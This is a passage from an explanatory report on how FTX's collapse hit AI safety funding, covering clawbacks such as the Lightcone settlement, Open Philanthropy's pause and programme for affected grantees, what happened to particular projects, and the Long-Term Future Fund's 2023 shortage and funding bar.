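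**Lightcone Infrastructure** held out for longer. It was then legally part of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024) reports that, according to the estate's complaint, CFAR received a $2 million grant in March 2022 and another $2.9 million in 14 transfers up to October. The estate also wanted $1 million that FTX had paid as a deposit on a hotel Lightcone was buying in Berkeley. It alleged that CFAR had ignored its letters for months in 2023.

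Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, denied that any FTX money had gone into buying the hotel. He believed the deposit had stayed with the escrow company, which was trying to return it. Lightcone had spent almost all of its actual grants on the work FTX meant them to support. The estate had turned down an earlier settlement offer that Habryka described as a large part of Lightcone's assets and cash.

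The estate sued CFAR and Lightcone on 13 May 2024, even though FTX had told the court early that year that it expected to pay customers and unsecured creditors with valid claims in full. Eric Monzo, a bankruptcy lawyer quoted by the Longterm Wiki, thought that full repayment might, at least in theory, end clawbacks.

Lightcone and the FTX estate settled for $1.7 million. In *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka puts this at around half of what Lightcone had received, although it is about 35% of the $4.9 million in the estate's complaint. Legal fees took another 15% of the FTX money, which by this account left Lightcone with roughly a third. Habryka also spent most of a year's energy on the legal defence, a large diversion for an organisation with a small staff.

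Lightcone did not have $1.7 million to spare, so Jaan Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided it, largely as an advance on future grants. Tallinn would withhold half of what SFF's recommenders later awarded Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million, which would take about $2.6 million in new awards. The settlement thus moved money from one of the few remaining funders of AI safety to FTX's creditors, for work that Lightcone had already done.

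### After the deadline

According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a January 2025 update from Open Philanthropy's counsel, the estate appeared not to have asked for more time before its deadline for bringing claims passed in November 2024. Most grantees it had not sued were probably safe. The main exception was anyone who had signed a tolling agreement, which extends the deadline. Negotiating over a demand letter did not extend it.

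Grantees outside the United States had slightly less certainty, because local law might give the estate longer to sue. One in New Zealand planned to wait out a six-year limit but doubted that the estate's lawyers would hire local counsel to recover a relatively small grant. Many American researchers were probably protected from the start for similar reasons, since a lawsuit over a $30,000 stipend could easily cost more than it recovered, and the recipient might have no money left to pay.

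By then FTX's creditors were doing much better than expected in 2022. In October 2024 the court approved a plan to pay 98% of them about 119% of their claims (PYMNTS, *FTX Creditors Will Earn 119% Profit in Bankruptcy Settlement*). The first payments went out in February 2025, and a fourth round was due to start on 31 March 2026 (Crypto Craft, *After Returning Billions Last Year, FTX Starts Another Creditor Payout Round*, 2026). These high repayments weakened the moral case for returning small grants, but people with unpaid promises got nothing unless the estate accepted that FTX owed them the money.

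The trust that took over the estate's claims was still suing in 2025, when it demanded $1.15 billion from a cryptocurrency mining company, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTX Trust Sues Crypto Miner Genesis Digital Over $1.15 Billion*. A case that late suggests that some claims outlived the ordinary deadline, perhaps through tolling agreements. A charity that signed one may have remained at risk in 2025 and 2026. But the trust's demand in the mining case was over 40 times what Effective Ventures repaid, and most charities' grants would be minor by comparison.

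### Money that grantees were afraid to spend

For two years, cautious grantees had to budget for the possibility that the estate might demand all their money back. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Howcroft in April 2023 that about a dozen recipients of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand letter, and many planned to "sit tight". An anonymous student with a grant of more than $150,000 was already trying to return it, and thought hundreds of other students had received between $10,000 and $50,000.

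An independent researcher who left grant money unspent might have to give up the research. Someone with $30,000 left from a stipend in November 2022 could keep living on it and risk having to repay it, or set it aside and look for other income. Setting it aside meant losing several months of work, even if the estate never asked for the money back. An organisation could spread the risk over a larger budget, but it could not hire new staff with money it held back for a possible claim.

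One small grantee waited until the deadline had passed and then donated the whole grant to GiveWell's top charities fund and GiveDirectly, which work on global health and poverty. The estate recovered nothing from this person, and the grant did not pay for the work the Future Fund had chosen to support.

The total amount that grantees held back is hard to estimate because few of them had any reason to announce it. Grants of less than $50,000 could have accounted for at most about $2 million, the combined value of the 119 such grants in the Future Fund's June count. That is only slightly more than Lightcone's settlement, but freezing all of it would have interrupted the work of up to 119 grantees, many of them individuals with no employer to cover the gap.

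## Which affected projects found other funders, and which did not?

Most of the professors and organisations whose later funding is known found some new money, mainly from Open Philanthropy or Jaan Tallinn. People working alone seem to have done worse. Open Philanthropy paid some of them to change careers, but that money did not keep their projects going, and at least one doctoral student had to leave Cambridge.

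### Open Philanthropy's pause

Only Open Philanthropy was large enough to replace much of what the Future Fund had promised, but within days of the collapse it paused most new grants in the same fields. The pause applied to its longtermist work, meaning work to improve the distant future, which at Open Philanthropy covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. It kept paying grants it had already promised, and it made exceptions for urgent requests, especially small ones, that looked very likely to meet whatever standard it adopted next.

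Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, said it would have to raise its funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it would make a grant. The collapse of FTX was one cause, because many more projects now needed the same money. The number of people doing longtermist work was also growing, and Open Philanthropy had less to spend. Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that its available assets lost almost half their value over 2022. The bar would probably have risen that winter even if FTX had survived, though by less.

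Open Philanthropy's pause ended around the turn of the year, and Karnofsky explained the new funding bar on 30 January 2023 in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*. Team leaders had ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some grants from FTX's funders, by roughly how much good each dollar did. They sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, because the first $1 million can help a project much more than the next. Karnofsky then merged the rankings and divided the list into tiers.

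To decide how far down the list to go, staff estimated what they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years. If the capital earns a real return *r* and the funder spends a fixed fraction *s* of the original sum every year, the money runs out after *n* years when *s* = *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*)). At a 5% return, that allows about 8% a year for 20 years or about 5.5% a year for 50, so making the money last two and a half times as long reduces annual spending by only about a third.

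Using these figures and a good deal of intuition, they decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and to fund tier 5 under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's recent longtermist grantmaking, by value, would have reached tier 4 or better, and about 70% would have reached tier 5 or better. Karnofsky's single best estimate was that 55% would have passed the new bar, which Future Fund projects also had to meet. The percentages exclude FTX grants, so they are only a rough guide to how those projects would have done.

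Open Philanthropy could have afforded to lower its funding bar for a while. According to Karnofsky, it could roughly double its spending before it was on course to use up its capital within about 20 years. Readers of the November announcement had already argued over whether it should spend more in an emergency. One pointed out that the affected projects had lost only their funding and still had the same people, ideas and vetting behind them, so an extra dollar should now do an unusually large amount of good. This reader suggested asking the Future Fund's former staff which grants they were most enthusiastic about and starting with those.

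Another reader replied that a grant from FTX did not prove a project was worth funding. Some projects might never find another backer, and Open Philanthropy could be left funding them for years. The reader preferred exit grants of about three months, to give people time to make other plans. The case for rescue seems stronger for projects that outside experts had reviewed than for small regrants that the fund's staff had approved within 72 hours. But the small regrants were also the cheapest to continue and the most likely to support a theorist working alone.

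### The programme for affected grantees

On 16 November 2022, five days after the bankruptcy filing, Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for help. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* set out who was eligible:

- people who had never received some or all of the money the fund had promised;
- people who had received money but wanted to set it aside to return to FTX's creditors or depositors;
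- people whose funding the collapse had affected in some other way, such as those expecting a share of another grantee's money.

Applicants' work had to concern biosecurity, AI risk or the longtermist part of effective altruism. Grantees with enough money for the next few months could still apply, as could organisations that did not want to pay salaries with money the estate might reclaim. Staff contacted some grantees in global health and animal welfare separately, since the Future Fund had supported few of them.

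According to one applicant, the instructions on the form were to attach what people had already sent the Future Fund and not to write anything new. The form had two boxes for describing the grant, one limited to fewer than 20 words and the other to fewer than 150. This spared people from writing a second proposal in the middle of a crisis. But a mathematician whose original regrant was based on a regrantor's recommendation might have had little to attach.

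Open Philanthropy intended to judge applications submitted through the form by the same standard as its other longtermist grants, with some allowance for the benefits of stability and continuity, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. It gave priority to urgent applications that were very likely to pass its new funding bar. It aimed to reply within six weeks to doubtful applications that had no deadline, but said it might take longer while it reconsidered where to set the bar. It set no closing date in the announcement.

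Some grantees had money they were afraid to spend, and a reader asked whether Open Philanthropy could promise to cover any clawbacks instead of replacing the money. If the estate rarely sued, this guarantee would cost little and let people keep working. Another reader objected that a guarantee can make a lawsuit more likely, because few creditors would bother to sue a philosophy student with no assets, but they might if a wealthy funder had agreed to pay. The same reader also saw merit in the idea, because replacing a grant costs the funder the full amount, as if a clawback were certain.

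Open Philanthropy did not expect to offer such guarantees. The estate's known demands turned out to go mostly to larger recipients, so guarantees for small stipends would probably have cost little, unless they provoked claims. Guarantees might have kept more research going per dollar than new grants did.

Open Philanthropy also invited other donors to join if there was a serious chance that they would give more than $250,000. They could add money to its own effort or ask it to forward particular kinds of applications, with the applicants' permission. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that money added to its effort would effectively replace its own, so a donor who wanted to fund a project that Open Philanthropy would reject had reason to ask for applications instead. This could have mattered for alignment theory if a donor knew the field well enough to disagree with the staff, but no such donor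 is known to have come forward.

### What the programme paid for

The clearest published result is a total of $753,162 for individual grantees' career transitions. Open Philanthropy classed this under building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, and last updated the figure in March 2024. The total is only part of the programme's spending, because organisations and many other recipients have separate entries in Open Philanthropy's grant records.

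A career-transition grant pays someone to move on from the project that the Future Fund had chosen. A recipient might use the time to find a job at an AI laboratory, begin a degree or leave the field. The grants could well have kept some people in AI safety even though their projects ended. Losing a project is a particular problem in theoretical research, where only one or two people may be pursuing an idea and nobody else can easily pick up a half-finished proof.

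The number of recipients is unknown, but the money would have supported about 20 people at $37,500 each, the amount Thomas Kwa received from the Future Fund. Recipients came from all the programme's subjects, so probably only a small minority had been doing alignment theory.

The staff who judged technical research gave professors more attention. Ajeya Cotra, who took over Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants that autumn, spent the first few months full-time on applicants affected by FTX. Cotra told prospective applicants in September 2023 that these were mostly academics running research groups, rather than independent organisations founded by members of the effective altruism community. Cotra was then the only person at Open Philanthropy whose main job was to fund technical AI safety research.

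According to the same comment, the bar for funding someone to start an organisation was different from, and higher than, the bar for paying them to study or change careers. New organisations, especially those with young and inexperienced founders, tended to bring complications that academic grants did not. The Future Fund had favoured new projects, so some of its grantees were the kind of applicant Open Philanthropy was most cautious about.

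Cotra returned to more normal grantmaking around late January 2023. By Cotra's estimate, Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million for technical AI safety in 2022 and a similar amount in 2023 up to October, but neither figure shows how much went to people affected by FTX's collapse. Berger listed the programme among the highlights of 2022 but did not give its cost. Five months after the programme opened, a reader commented on the announcement to ask how many grants it had made and for how much, but nobody replied there.

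### Emergency money from other donors

Several people tried to organise faster help. Nonlinear, a small organisation that supports AI safety projects, announced emergency funding on 13 November, three days before Open Philanthropy opened its form. It invited Future Fund grantees to apply if less than $10,000 of bridge funding would make a substantial difference. A crowdfunding proposal followed on 15 November and a job-matching service on 21 November.

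Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, referred willing donors to Open Philanthropy if they could give more than $250,000 and to Nonlinear if they could not. In an email that Effective Altruism Forum user JanB published with permission, Alexander noted that some forum users had concerns about Nonlinear. He also wrote that Open Philanthropy was getting advice from the Future Fund's former team.

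Alexander expected both groups to help some projects they would normally have considered marginal, because they also wanted to protect effective altruism's reputation as a safe place to do charitable work. This is hard to reconcile with Open Philanthropy's promise to apply its usual standard. Alexander relied only on public posts, so Open Philanthropy's written policy is better evidence of how it made decisions, although an allowance for continuity could also have led it to fund some close cases.

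Other sources were small or had inconvenient deadlines. One round of AI safety microgrants had $6,000 in total and offered up to $2,000 per grant. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, offered a generous doctoral fellowship in AI existential safety, but applications closed on 15 November, four days after the bankruptcy filing. The US National Science Foundation had a $20 million pool for AI safety research, with grants of up to $800,000. Its first deadline was in May 2023, and the money was mostly for research on monitoring AI systems and making them robust.

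It is unclear how much money the volunteers' efforts paid out. A few thousand dollars could cover a month or two of rent while someone waited to hear from Open Philanthropy, but it could not replace a grant that was funding a year or more of research.

### What happened to particular projects

The table covers ten projects that had received or were expecting money from the Future Fund or the FTX Foundation. "Unclear" means the amount or funder is unconfirmed.

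| Project | Promised | Paid by FTX's collapse | Later funder | Later sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lionel Levine, Cornell | $1,500,000 | Unclear | Open Philanthropy | $342,645 | New support for alignment research |
| ARC | $1,250,000 | All | Open Philanthropy | $1,250,000 | Gave up the FTX money and continued |
| ALTER | $520,000 in two grants | Unclear | Jaan Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants | $339,900 | New general support |
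| AI Safety Camp | $290,000 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Continued online |
| AI Safety Support | $200,000 | Unclear | Open Philanthropy | Unclear | New support for one training programme |
| Korbinian Kettnaker, Cambridge | $158,000 | None | None by February 2023 | None | Left and put the doctorate on hold |
| EffiSciences | $135,000 | Unclear | Jaan Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants | $10,000 | Small later grant |
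| Thomas Kwa | $37,500 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Later took a research job |
| Tom Goldstein, Maryland | Unclear | Unclear | Open Philanthropy | $350,000 | Three years of new support |
| AI Worldview Prize | Up to $1.5 million for one entry | None | Open Philanthropy | $225,000 | Cancelled; a smaller contest followed |

These ten are not a representative sample of the fund's grantees. A project that finds a new funder usually appears in that funder's grant records, while someone who gives up research for an ordinary job has no reason to announce it. Kettnaker's case is public because a journalist reported it. The table therefore probably overstates the recovery, and it is most likely to omit people with small personal grants.

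Open Philanthropy later recommended $342,645 for Lionel Levine's research at Cornell on AI alignment and safety, about 23% of the $1.5 million that the Future Fund had promised. If none of the FTX money had arrived, the group was about $1.16 million short, an amount equal to nearly two-thirds of everything the Future Fund is known to have promised for clearly theoretical work. But if Cornell had received the whole grant and kept it, the group lost nothing and the new award was additional funding.

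It is also unclear whether the new grant was meant to replace the lost funding. Open Philanthropy's record of the grant does not mention the programme for affected grantees, and the date of the award is unconfirmed. A connection is quite likely, though, because Levine fits Cotra's description of the applicants from that first winter. Either way, the 23% compares the sizes of two awards and does not measure how much of Levine's work survived.

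ALTER replaced a larger share of its promised money, which was for a mathematician's salary and a wider programme. The announcement of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's second round of 2023 lists $339,900 for ALTER, about 65% of the two FTX grants combined (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The money came from Tallinn through Lightspeed Grants, a separate process run alongside SFF's own, and $316,900 of it was in a first tranche.

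SFF recommended no further funding for ALTER through its own process. Its recommenders made their decisions after Lightspeed's and took Lightspeed's grants into account, to avoid giving applicants to both more than they needed. The lack of a further recommendation therefore does not show that they thought poorly of ALTER's work.

The new grant was for general support, so ALTER could spend it on the mathematician, policy work or something else. It also came at least seven months after the collapse. An organisation with other income might get through such a gap by delaying a hire, but a mathematician waiting to start could easily take another job in that time.

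Korbinian Kettnaker began a four-year doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. The $158,000 grant was to help pay annual fees of about £27,000 and a stipend of £18,000, but the money had not arrived by November. Howcroft reported that the college set a deadline of 31 January to find another source, and that Kettnaker left the next day after asking to put the place on hold for the rest of the academic year.

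Nonlinear's maximum would have covered only about two months of those costs. Open Philanthropy's six-week target would have allowed a decision before the college's deadline, but it is unclear whether Kettnaker applied or whether his research fell within Open Philanthropy's focus areas. It is also unclear whether he later returned. His doctorate used methods close to those of the philosophical side of alignment theory, but the reported description doesn't show that it was about alignment, so the $158,000 should not be added to the theory total.

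AI Safety Camp survived the loss of the Future Fund but was short of money for some time. It ran an online edition in 2023. In January 2024 its organisers announced that they were running the ninth edition without funding and could not afford to do so again. Donors then gave money, and a tenth edition followed in 2025. Because the 2024 shortage came more than a year after the collapse, it probably had other causes too, including higher standards at the remaining funders and disagreement about how useful the camp was.

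AI Safety Support ran general coaching, events and training when the Future Fund chose to fund it, but its new money was for a specific course. According to Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — AI Safety Technical Program*, Open Philanthropy later chose AI Safety Support and the AI company Conjecture to receive grants for the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which improves people's technical skills in machine learning. Conjecture was to receive $223,569. The grants helped to train engineers but did not replace broader support that might have reached theorists.

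Apart Research, which runs short research competitions in AI safety, also had support from the Future Fund and was still operating in 2025. Its survival does not show whether it would have grown faster or hired earlier if FTX had not collapsed.

Independent researchers on short stipends may have been hurt mainly when they needed new funding. The Future Fund had approved Kwa's three-month grant by the end of June 2022, so the work it paid for had probably finished before November. Aaron Scher's grant was for the summer, and the Future Fund probably honored both. But anyone who finished a short stipend that autumn had to find the next one while the Future Fund was closed and Open Philanthropy had paused.

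By 2025, Kwa had joined METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and that began as ARC's evaluations team. Kwa stayed in AI safety, in work that relies on experiments. Many researchers make such moves by choice, so it would be a mistake to attribute this one to FTX. It is unclear what Evan Murphy, who also had a stipend from the fund, lived on afterwards.

The AI Worldview Prize was still open for entries when the Future Fund closed, and it was never awarded. In September 2022 the fund had offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that greatly changed its views on when advanced AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be. Open Philanthropy ran a contest on similar questions in 2023, with prizes totaling $225,000, and described it as a successor. People who had already written entries could reuse them. Most entries would have been about forecasting or the size of the risk,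 so the cancellation had very little effect on alignment theory in the strict sense.

### Did theory fare worse than experiment?

Tom Goldstein's grant at the University of Maryland is the closest comparison to Levine's. Goldstein studies how neural networks generalise to inputs they did not see in training. Researchers investigate this largely by training and testing networks. Open Philanthropy awarded $350,000 over three years and said explicitly that the money came from its programme for Future Fund grantees. It also said on the grant's page that applications were still open.

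The awards to Levine and Goldstein differ by only about 2%. On this evidence, Open Philanthropy was willing to give a theorist about as much as an experimentalist. Levine's award was much smaller than the sum originally promised, but the sum Goldstein had been expecting is unconfirmed, so it is unclear which of them recovered the larger share. Open Philanthropy ranked grants in parts, which could also explain a sharp cut to a $1.5 million grant in any field, since staff might have thought the first few hundred thousand dollars well worth spending and the rest less so.

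Theorists may still have had a harder time, partly because they had fewer places to apply than professors who trained models. Open Philanthropy's 2022 open call was for alignment projects that work with deep learning systems, and the National Science Foundation's money mostly suited experimental work too. Theory is also hard for a generalist to judge, and Cotra was evaluating technical proposals almost alone. In October 2023 Cotra advertised for a specialist in a single field of AI safety research, giving alignment theory as one example. Until then, a good but unfamiliar mathematical proposal may have had to wait for someone who could assess it.

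Tallinn's money partly made up for this. The 2023 round that supported ALTER also included $100,400 through Lightspeed Grants for a project on agent foundations. ARC's grant from Open Philanthropy also helped, if it was meant as a replacement.

Finding another funder seems to have depended more on belonging to an institution than on whether the work was theoretical or experimental. Levine and Goldstein had university posts, and ARC and ALTER were organisations with staff who could negotiate with funders. They could keep working, at least for a time, while a funder decided. People who lived on their grants could not, and theorists were probably more likely than experimentalists to live this way because they needed no laboratory. If so, theory lost more people even if funders had nothing against it.

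A better test would follow the four largely experimental university projects to which the Future Fund had promised a total of $2.06 million. It would need to show how much of each grant the fund had paid by November 2022, how much the researchers kept, and what they raised afterwards. Without the payment dates, a professor who lost the whole grant and partly replaced it looks the same as one who kept the grant and won a second.

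## Why did the Long-Term Future Fund run short of money?

In July 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had about one month's spending in reserve. FTX's collapse was partly to blame, because it left the whole field with less money and more projects in need of funding. But applications to the LTFF had been rising well before November 2022, and in 2023 the fund was also giving up its regular grants from Open Philanthropy. New donations closed much of the funding gap within a few months, though the LTFF became much more selective in the meantime.

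### How the LTFF sets its funding bar

*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, published by the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in August 2023, explained to donors how the fund evaluates applications. One fund manager takes charge of each application, weighs its benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may add their own scores, and the LTFF makes the grant if the average is above its funding bar. In practice, one person assessed most applications at the time and the chair then did a quick check, according to a manager's answer in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023).

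The funding bar is the lowest score *t* for which *C*(*t*) ≤ *B*, where *C*(*t*) is the total cost of the applications that score above *t* in a given period and *B* is the money available for that period. A fall in donations lowers *B*, and a rise in good applications increases *C*(*t*) at any given score. In 2023 the LTFF experienced both changes, each of which raises the bar.

Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, ranked the previous six months of applications by score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. The running total shows roughly how much money it would have taken to fund every application above a given score.

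| Period | Bar | Cost over six months, given 2023 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | 2.0 | about $7.5 million |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | about $5 million |
| August 2023 | 2.9 | between $1 million and $5 million |

The scores are less exact than the decimals suggest. Managers mainly try to judge whether a grant meets the threshold for funding, so they take less care over scores far above or below it.

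Averaging scores can also count against work that divides the managers. If three of them gave an unfamiliar mathematical agenda scores of 5, 2 and 1, the average would be about 2.67, high enough for funding in early 2023 but too low that August. The LTFF partly corrects for this. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) explain in *May 2023 to March 2024* that its managers lean towards funding a project when one of them is very excited and the others are neutral. They describe a $99,330 grant for websites and other online services for the AI safety field that passed a vote even though two of the three managers who had examined it closely were unconvinced. An alignment theorist with one strong supporter on the committee would therefore have had a better chance than the average alone suggests.

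### More applications and a higher bar

Applications to the LTFF averaged 35 a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022, and 90 in early 2023. Most of this growth came before FTX's collapse, since 34 of the 55 additional monthly applications had appeared by the 2022 average, which includes only about seven weeks after the bankruptcy. One fund manager recalled a fivefold rise in volume over one to two years, but these averages show an increase of about 2.6 times.

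The later rise, from 69 to 90, may well include people who would otherwise have gone to the Future Fund or one of its regrantors. But public interest in AI was also growing quickly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Applicants also came from SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. Many participants wanted stipends to continue the research they had begun there. The LTFF had helped create some of this demand, which it could not meet a year later, by giving the programme $316,000 in June 2022.

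The LTFF raised its funding bar from 2.0 to 2.5 at the end of 2022. Asya Bergal, the LTFF's chair, had estimated the new level by looking at funding gaps across the field. Bergal and colleagues attribute the change to a fall in the total funding available for projects concerned with the long-term future, so FTX's collapse affected the bar even before the LTFF's own reserves were nearly gone. If the managers scored consistently over time, the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants the LTFF had made earlier in 2022.

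The higher bar seems to have offset most of the growth in applications. The LTFF made about $10 million in grants in 2022, or roughly $830,000 a month. With the applications it was receiving in 2023, the old bar would have cost about $1.25 million a month, and the higher one brought this back to about $830,000 by Parikh's estimate. Actual spending in spring 2023 was about $1 million a month. On these rough figures, the shortage that summer came largely from a lack of income.

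### One month of reserves

On 3 July 2023 the LTFF had $992,870.53. It had spent an average of about $1 million a month from March to May, so at that rate its money would have lasted about 30 days without new income. Bergal hoped to raise at least $10 million for the coming year.

Individual donors were giving about $120,000 a month. At that rate, the reserves would have fallen by $880,000 a month and lasted about five weeks. Donations had been declining for a year, and the fund manager Linchuan Zhang (Linch, 2023) thought much of the weakness probably came from the FTX crash and the funding gaps it left at other organisations. Donors who might have supported the LTFF now had many other urgent requests. Falling technology share and cryptocurrency prices had also left some of them with less to give.

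Losing FTX's own gifts made much less difference. The LTFF received roughly $750,000 from FTX in 2022, which would have paid for less than a month of its grants in spring 2023. The collapse's indirect effects, on other donors and on competition for their money, were probably larger.

The LTFF also had small reserves because it did not try to build up large ones. It evened out its spending over a few months but generally not over several years. If it received an unusually large gift, it would lower its bar for grants and look for more applicants instead of saving the money for a bad year. Its managers thought donors could invest unused money better than the fund could, and donors had criticised other funds for holding on to money. This policy was reasonable while donations were fairly steady, but it left the LTFF with little protection when several sources of income weakened at the same time.

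While it waited for money, the LTFF put on hold the lowest-rated 40% or so of the grants that its managers thought worth making at the current standard. Bergal expected to make several of them after the fundraising.

The managers also tried to refer some held applications to other funders. Lightspeed Grants and Manifund had recently begun making grants. Holding and referring applications took time, and decisions near the funding bar needed more thought because the competing projects were better. In September the managers said the median response time was about a month and the average about two. A researcher whose stipend was ending could wait two months for an answer on a grant that might have been approved easily in 2022.

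### The separation from Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022 (40% by Linch's account). It also paid all of EA Funds' operating costs, about $700,000 a year across its four funds, and employed Bergal while she chaired the LTFF. Her supervisor at Open Philanthropy, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of the British charity that EA Funds belonged to.

In August 2023, EA Funds announced that it and Open Philanthropy would become more independent of each other. Bergal would step down as chair, and Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grants with a six-month match of $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. EA Funds hoped the change would bring more perspectives into grantmaking, make small projects less dependent on one funder and leave people freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also wanted to reduce the risk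 that either organisation's actions would damage the other's reputation.

The separation was partly related to FTX. Parikh wrote that the closure of the Future Fund had made both organisations keener on having a grantmaker that was clearly independent of Open Philanthropy. With FTX gone, small projects depended even more on the one large funder that remained. But the way the two organisations separated made the LTFF's income less certain just as its reserves were running out.

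EA Funds worked out the expected shortfall for each month:

- Donors would give about $120,000.
- Open Philanthropy would add $240,000, making $360,000 in all.
- The LTFF could make $1 million in grants above its bar, so it would be $640,000 short.

Another $213,000 a month in donations, matched two to one, would have filled the gap if the match had been unlimited. Full funding for six months would have required about $2 million from donors and $4 million from Open Philanthropy, which had offered only $3.5 million. Linch's later appeal took this limit into account and set a target of $6.2 million, including $200,000 for operating costs. The match could provide $3.5 million of that, and the other $2.7 million had to come from other donors.

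The amount Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF would now depend on how much other donors gave, and could be more or less than before. If the LTFF's income in 2022 was about the same as the $10 million it granted, Open Philanthropy's 45% came to roughly $375,000 a month. The match could provide up to $583,000 a month, but only $240,000 if donations stayed at their usual level. Open Philanthropy would also supply two-thirds of all matched money, a larger share than in 2022.

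Open Philanthropy would not match gifts from funders who gave more than $5 million a year to the LTFF and its sister fund for effective altruism projects, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. It wanted the LTFF to find new supporters instead of becoming dependent on another existing major donor. As a result, the LTFF had to raise most of the money from people who could give much less.

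Some of those people were sceptical. One longtime effective altruist donor commented on the announcement that they had long suspected EA Funds of using the LTFF and its sister fund to give money to the grantmakers' friends, with doubtful results. The donor acknowledged that this impression might be out of date or unfair to the LTFF. Fair or not, it shows why a fund that supports obscure research on the word of people in a small field may struggle to attract donations from the public.

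Open Philanthropy could have taken over some of the applications, but it had little capacity to do so. A manager who worked at both organisations estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy, which had no open application for direct AI safety research at the time. According to Parikh, Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating every good application that the LTFF could not afford to fund. Its decision not to fund a project is therefore weak evidence of the project's quality, and people whom the LTFF turned down could not count on Open Philanthropy for a second chance.

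### What the shortage meant for theorists

The LTFF mattered more to independent theorists than its size suggests. From January 2022 to April 2023, it awarded at least ten grants whose stated purpose was clearly theoretical, worth about $569,000. They included $180,000 for a year of John Wentworth's research, $64,000 to free the doctoral student Daniel Herrmann from teaching, and $30,000 for Tamsin Leake to spend six months on formal alignment and agent foundations. These ten grants made up about 4% of the $13.0 million the LTFF recommended. The true share was probably higher, since many other grants were described only as alignment research.

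Theory grants continued after the bar rose. Five of the ten came between August and October 2022, and the other five between February and April 2023. The later grants were mostly smaller, averaging about $23,000 apart from Vanessa Kosoy's, compared with about $75,000 for the earlier five. Several of the later grants covered only three to six months, while Wentworth's covered a year. Ten grants are too few to show a trend, and applicants may have asked for less, but people with shorter stipends have to reapply sooner.

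Vanessa Kosoy's $100,000 grant of April 2023 covered half of a two-year stipend and followed a grant of similar size in late 2020. Oliver Habryka expected the research mainly to expose confusions and mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works, so that other researchers could choose better among the many possible approaches to alignment. He had little confidence in this specific prediction.

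The benefit of theoretical alignment research is hard to compare with that of a new interpretability tool or a trained engineer, because it depends on other people using the results, perhaps years later. When the LTFF could fund most of the promising people, it could support such work on trust. Once the bar rose, a fund manager had to conclude that the work was better than other good projects, which is much harder when the manager has not closely followed the mathematics.

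Alexander Turner's grant shows the pressure on cash more directly. The LTFF approved $220,000 for a year of research on shard theory, which concerns how rewards during training shape a system's values, and on the inner workings of systems trained by reinforcement learning. The work was therefore only partly theoretical. Turner had already received three LTFF grants of about $30,000 each, and a team led by Turner had recently received $115,411 for research on steering a model by changing its internal activity.

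Habryka was sceptical of Turner's approach but had found more insight in it than he expected. He thought it more important to reward research that proved him partly wrong than research whose effects he was already sure of. This is a sensible rule for a funder who cannot tell which theory will succeed, because a manager who backs only theories they already believe would leave their own mistakes uncorrected.

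The LTFF approved Turner's grant in April but had not paid it when its report came out that summer. Two other grants described in the report were also unpaid. The three came to $328,840, about a third of the fund's reserves on 3 July, and Turner's alone would have taken 22% of the reserves. The report gives no reason for the delay, which may have been partly administrative. But with only one month's money, the fund could hardly have paid several stipends of this size without delaying many smaller ones.

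The LTFF also published hypothetical grants, composites of real applications, to show what it could fund at different budgets. One was $85,000 for a computer science graduate to spend a year moving into agent foundations, after an earlier grant for training in machine learning safety had produced no substantial results. This grant would have met the LTFF's funding bar before November 2022 but not the higher bar that followed. The example suggests that some newcomers to theory missed out on grants, although this applicant's weak record may have mattered more than the subject. An applicant with strong earlier results would presumably have scored higher for the same project.

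### Should the LTFF have cut stipends?

The LTFF could have stretched its money by paying each researcher less. Its managers often started from about 70% of what they expected an applicant to earn in a similar industry job. They adjusted requests that were far from this amount, and were more willing to reduce a high request than to raise a low one. Parikh defended the approach, arguing that some applicants could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company. The stipends also came without health insurance, an office or much security.

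Habryka used the same starting point but thought self-employed people should generally receive 20% to 40% more, to cover costs that an employer would normally pay. For someone who could earn $200,000 in industry, that starting point gives $140,000. The increase for self-employment raises it to between $168,000 and $196,000, which can cancel nearly all of the original discount.

After FTX collapsed, Habryka began to reconsider how much grantees should be paid. Many good projects could no longer afford their previous stipends. Lower pay would help the field survive another sudden loss of funding, but the LTFF would also lose talented people to better-paid work. Habryka was unsure which mattered more. Growing public concern about AI might bring in new donors, or it might draw more people into the field and push wages down.

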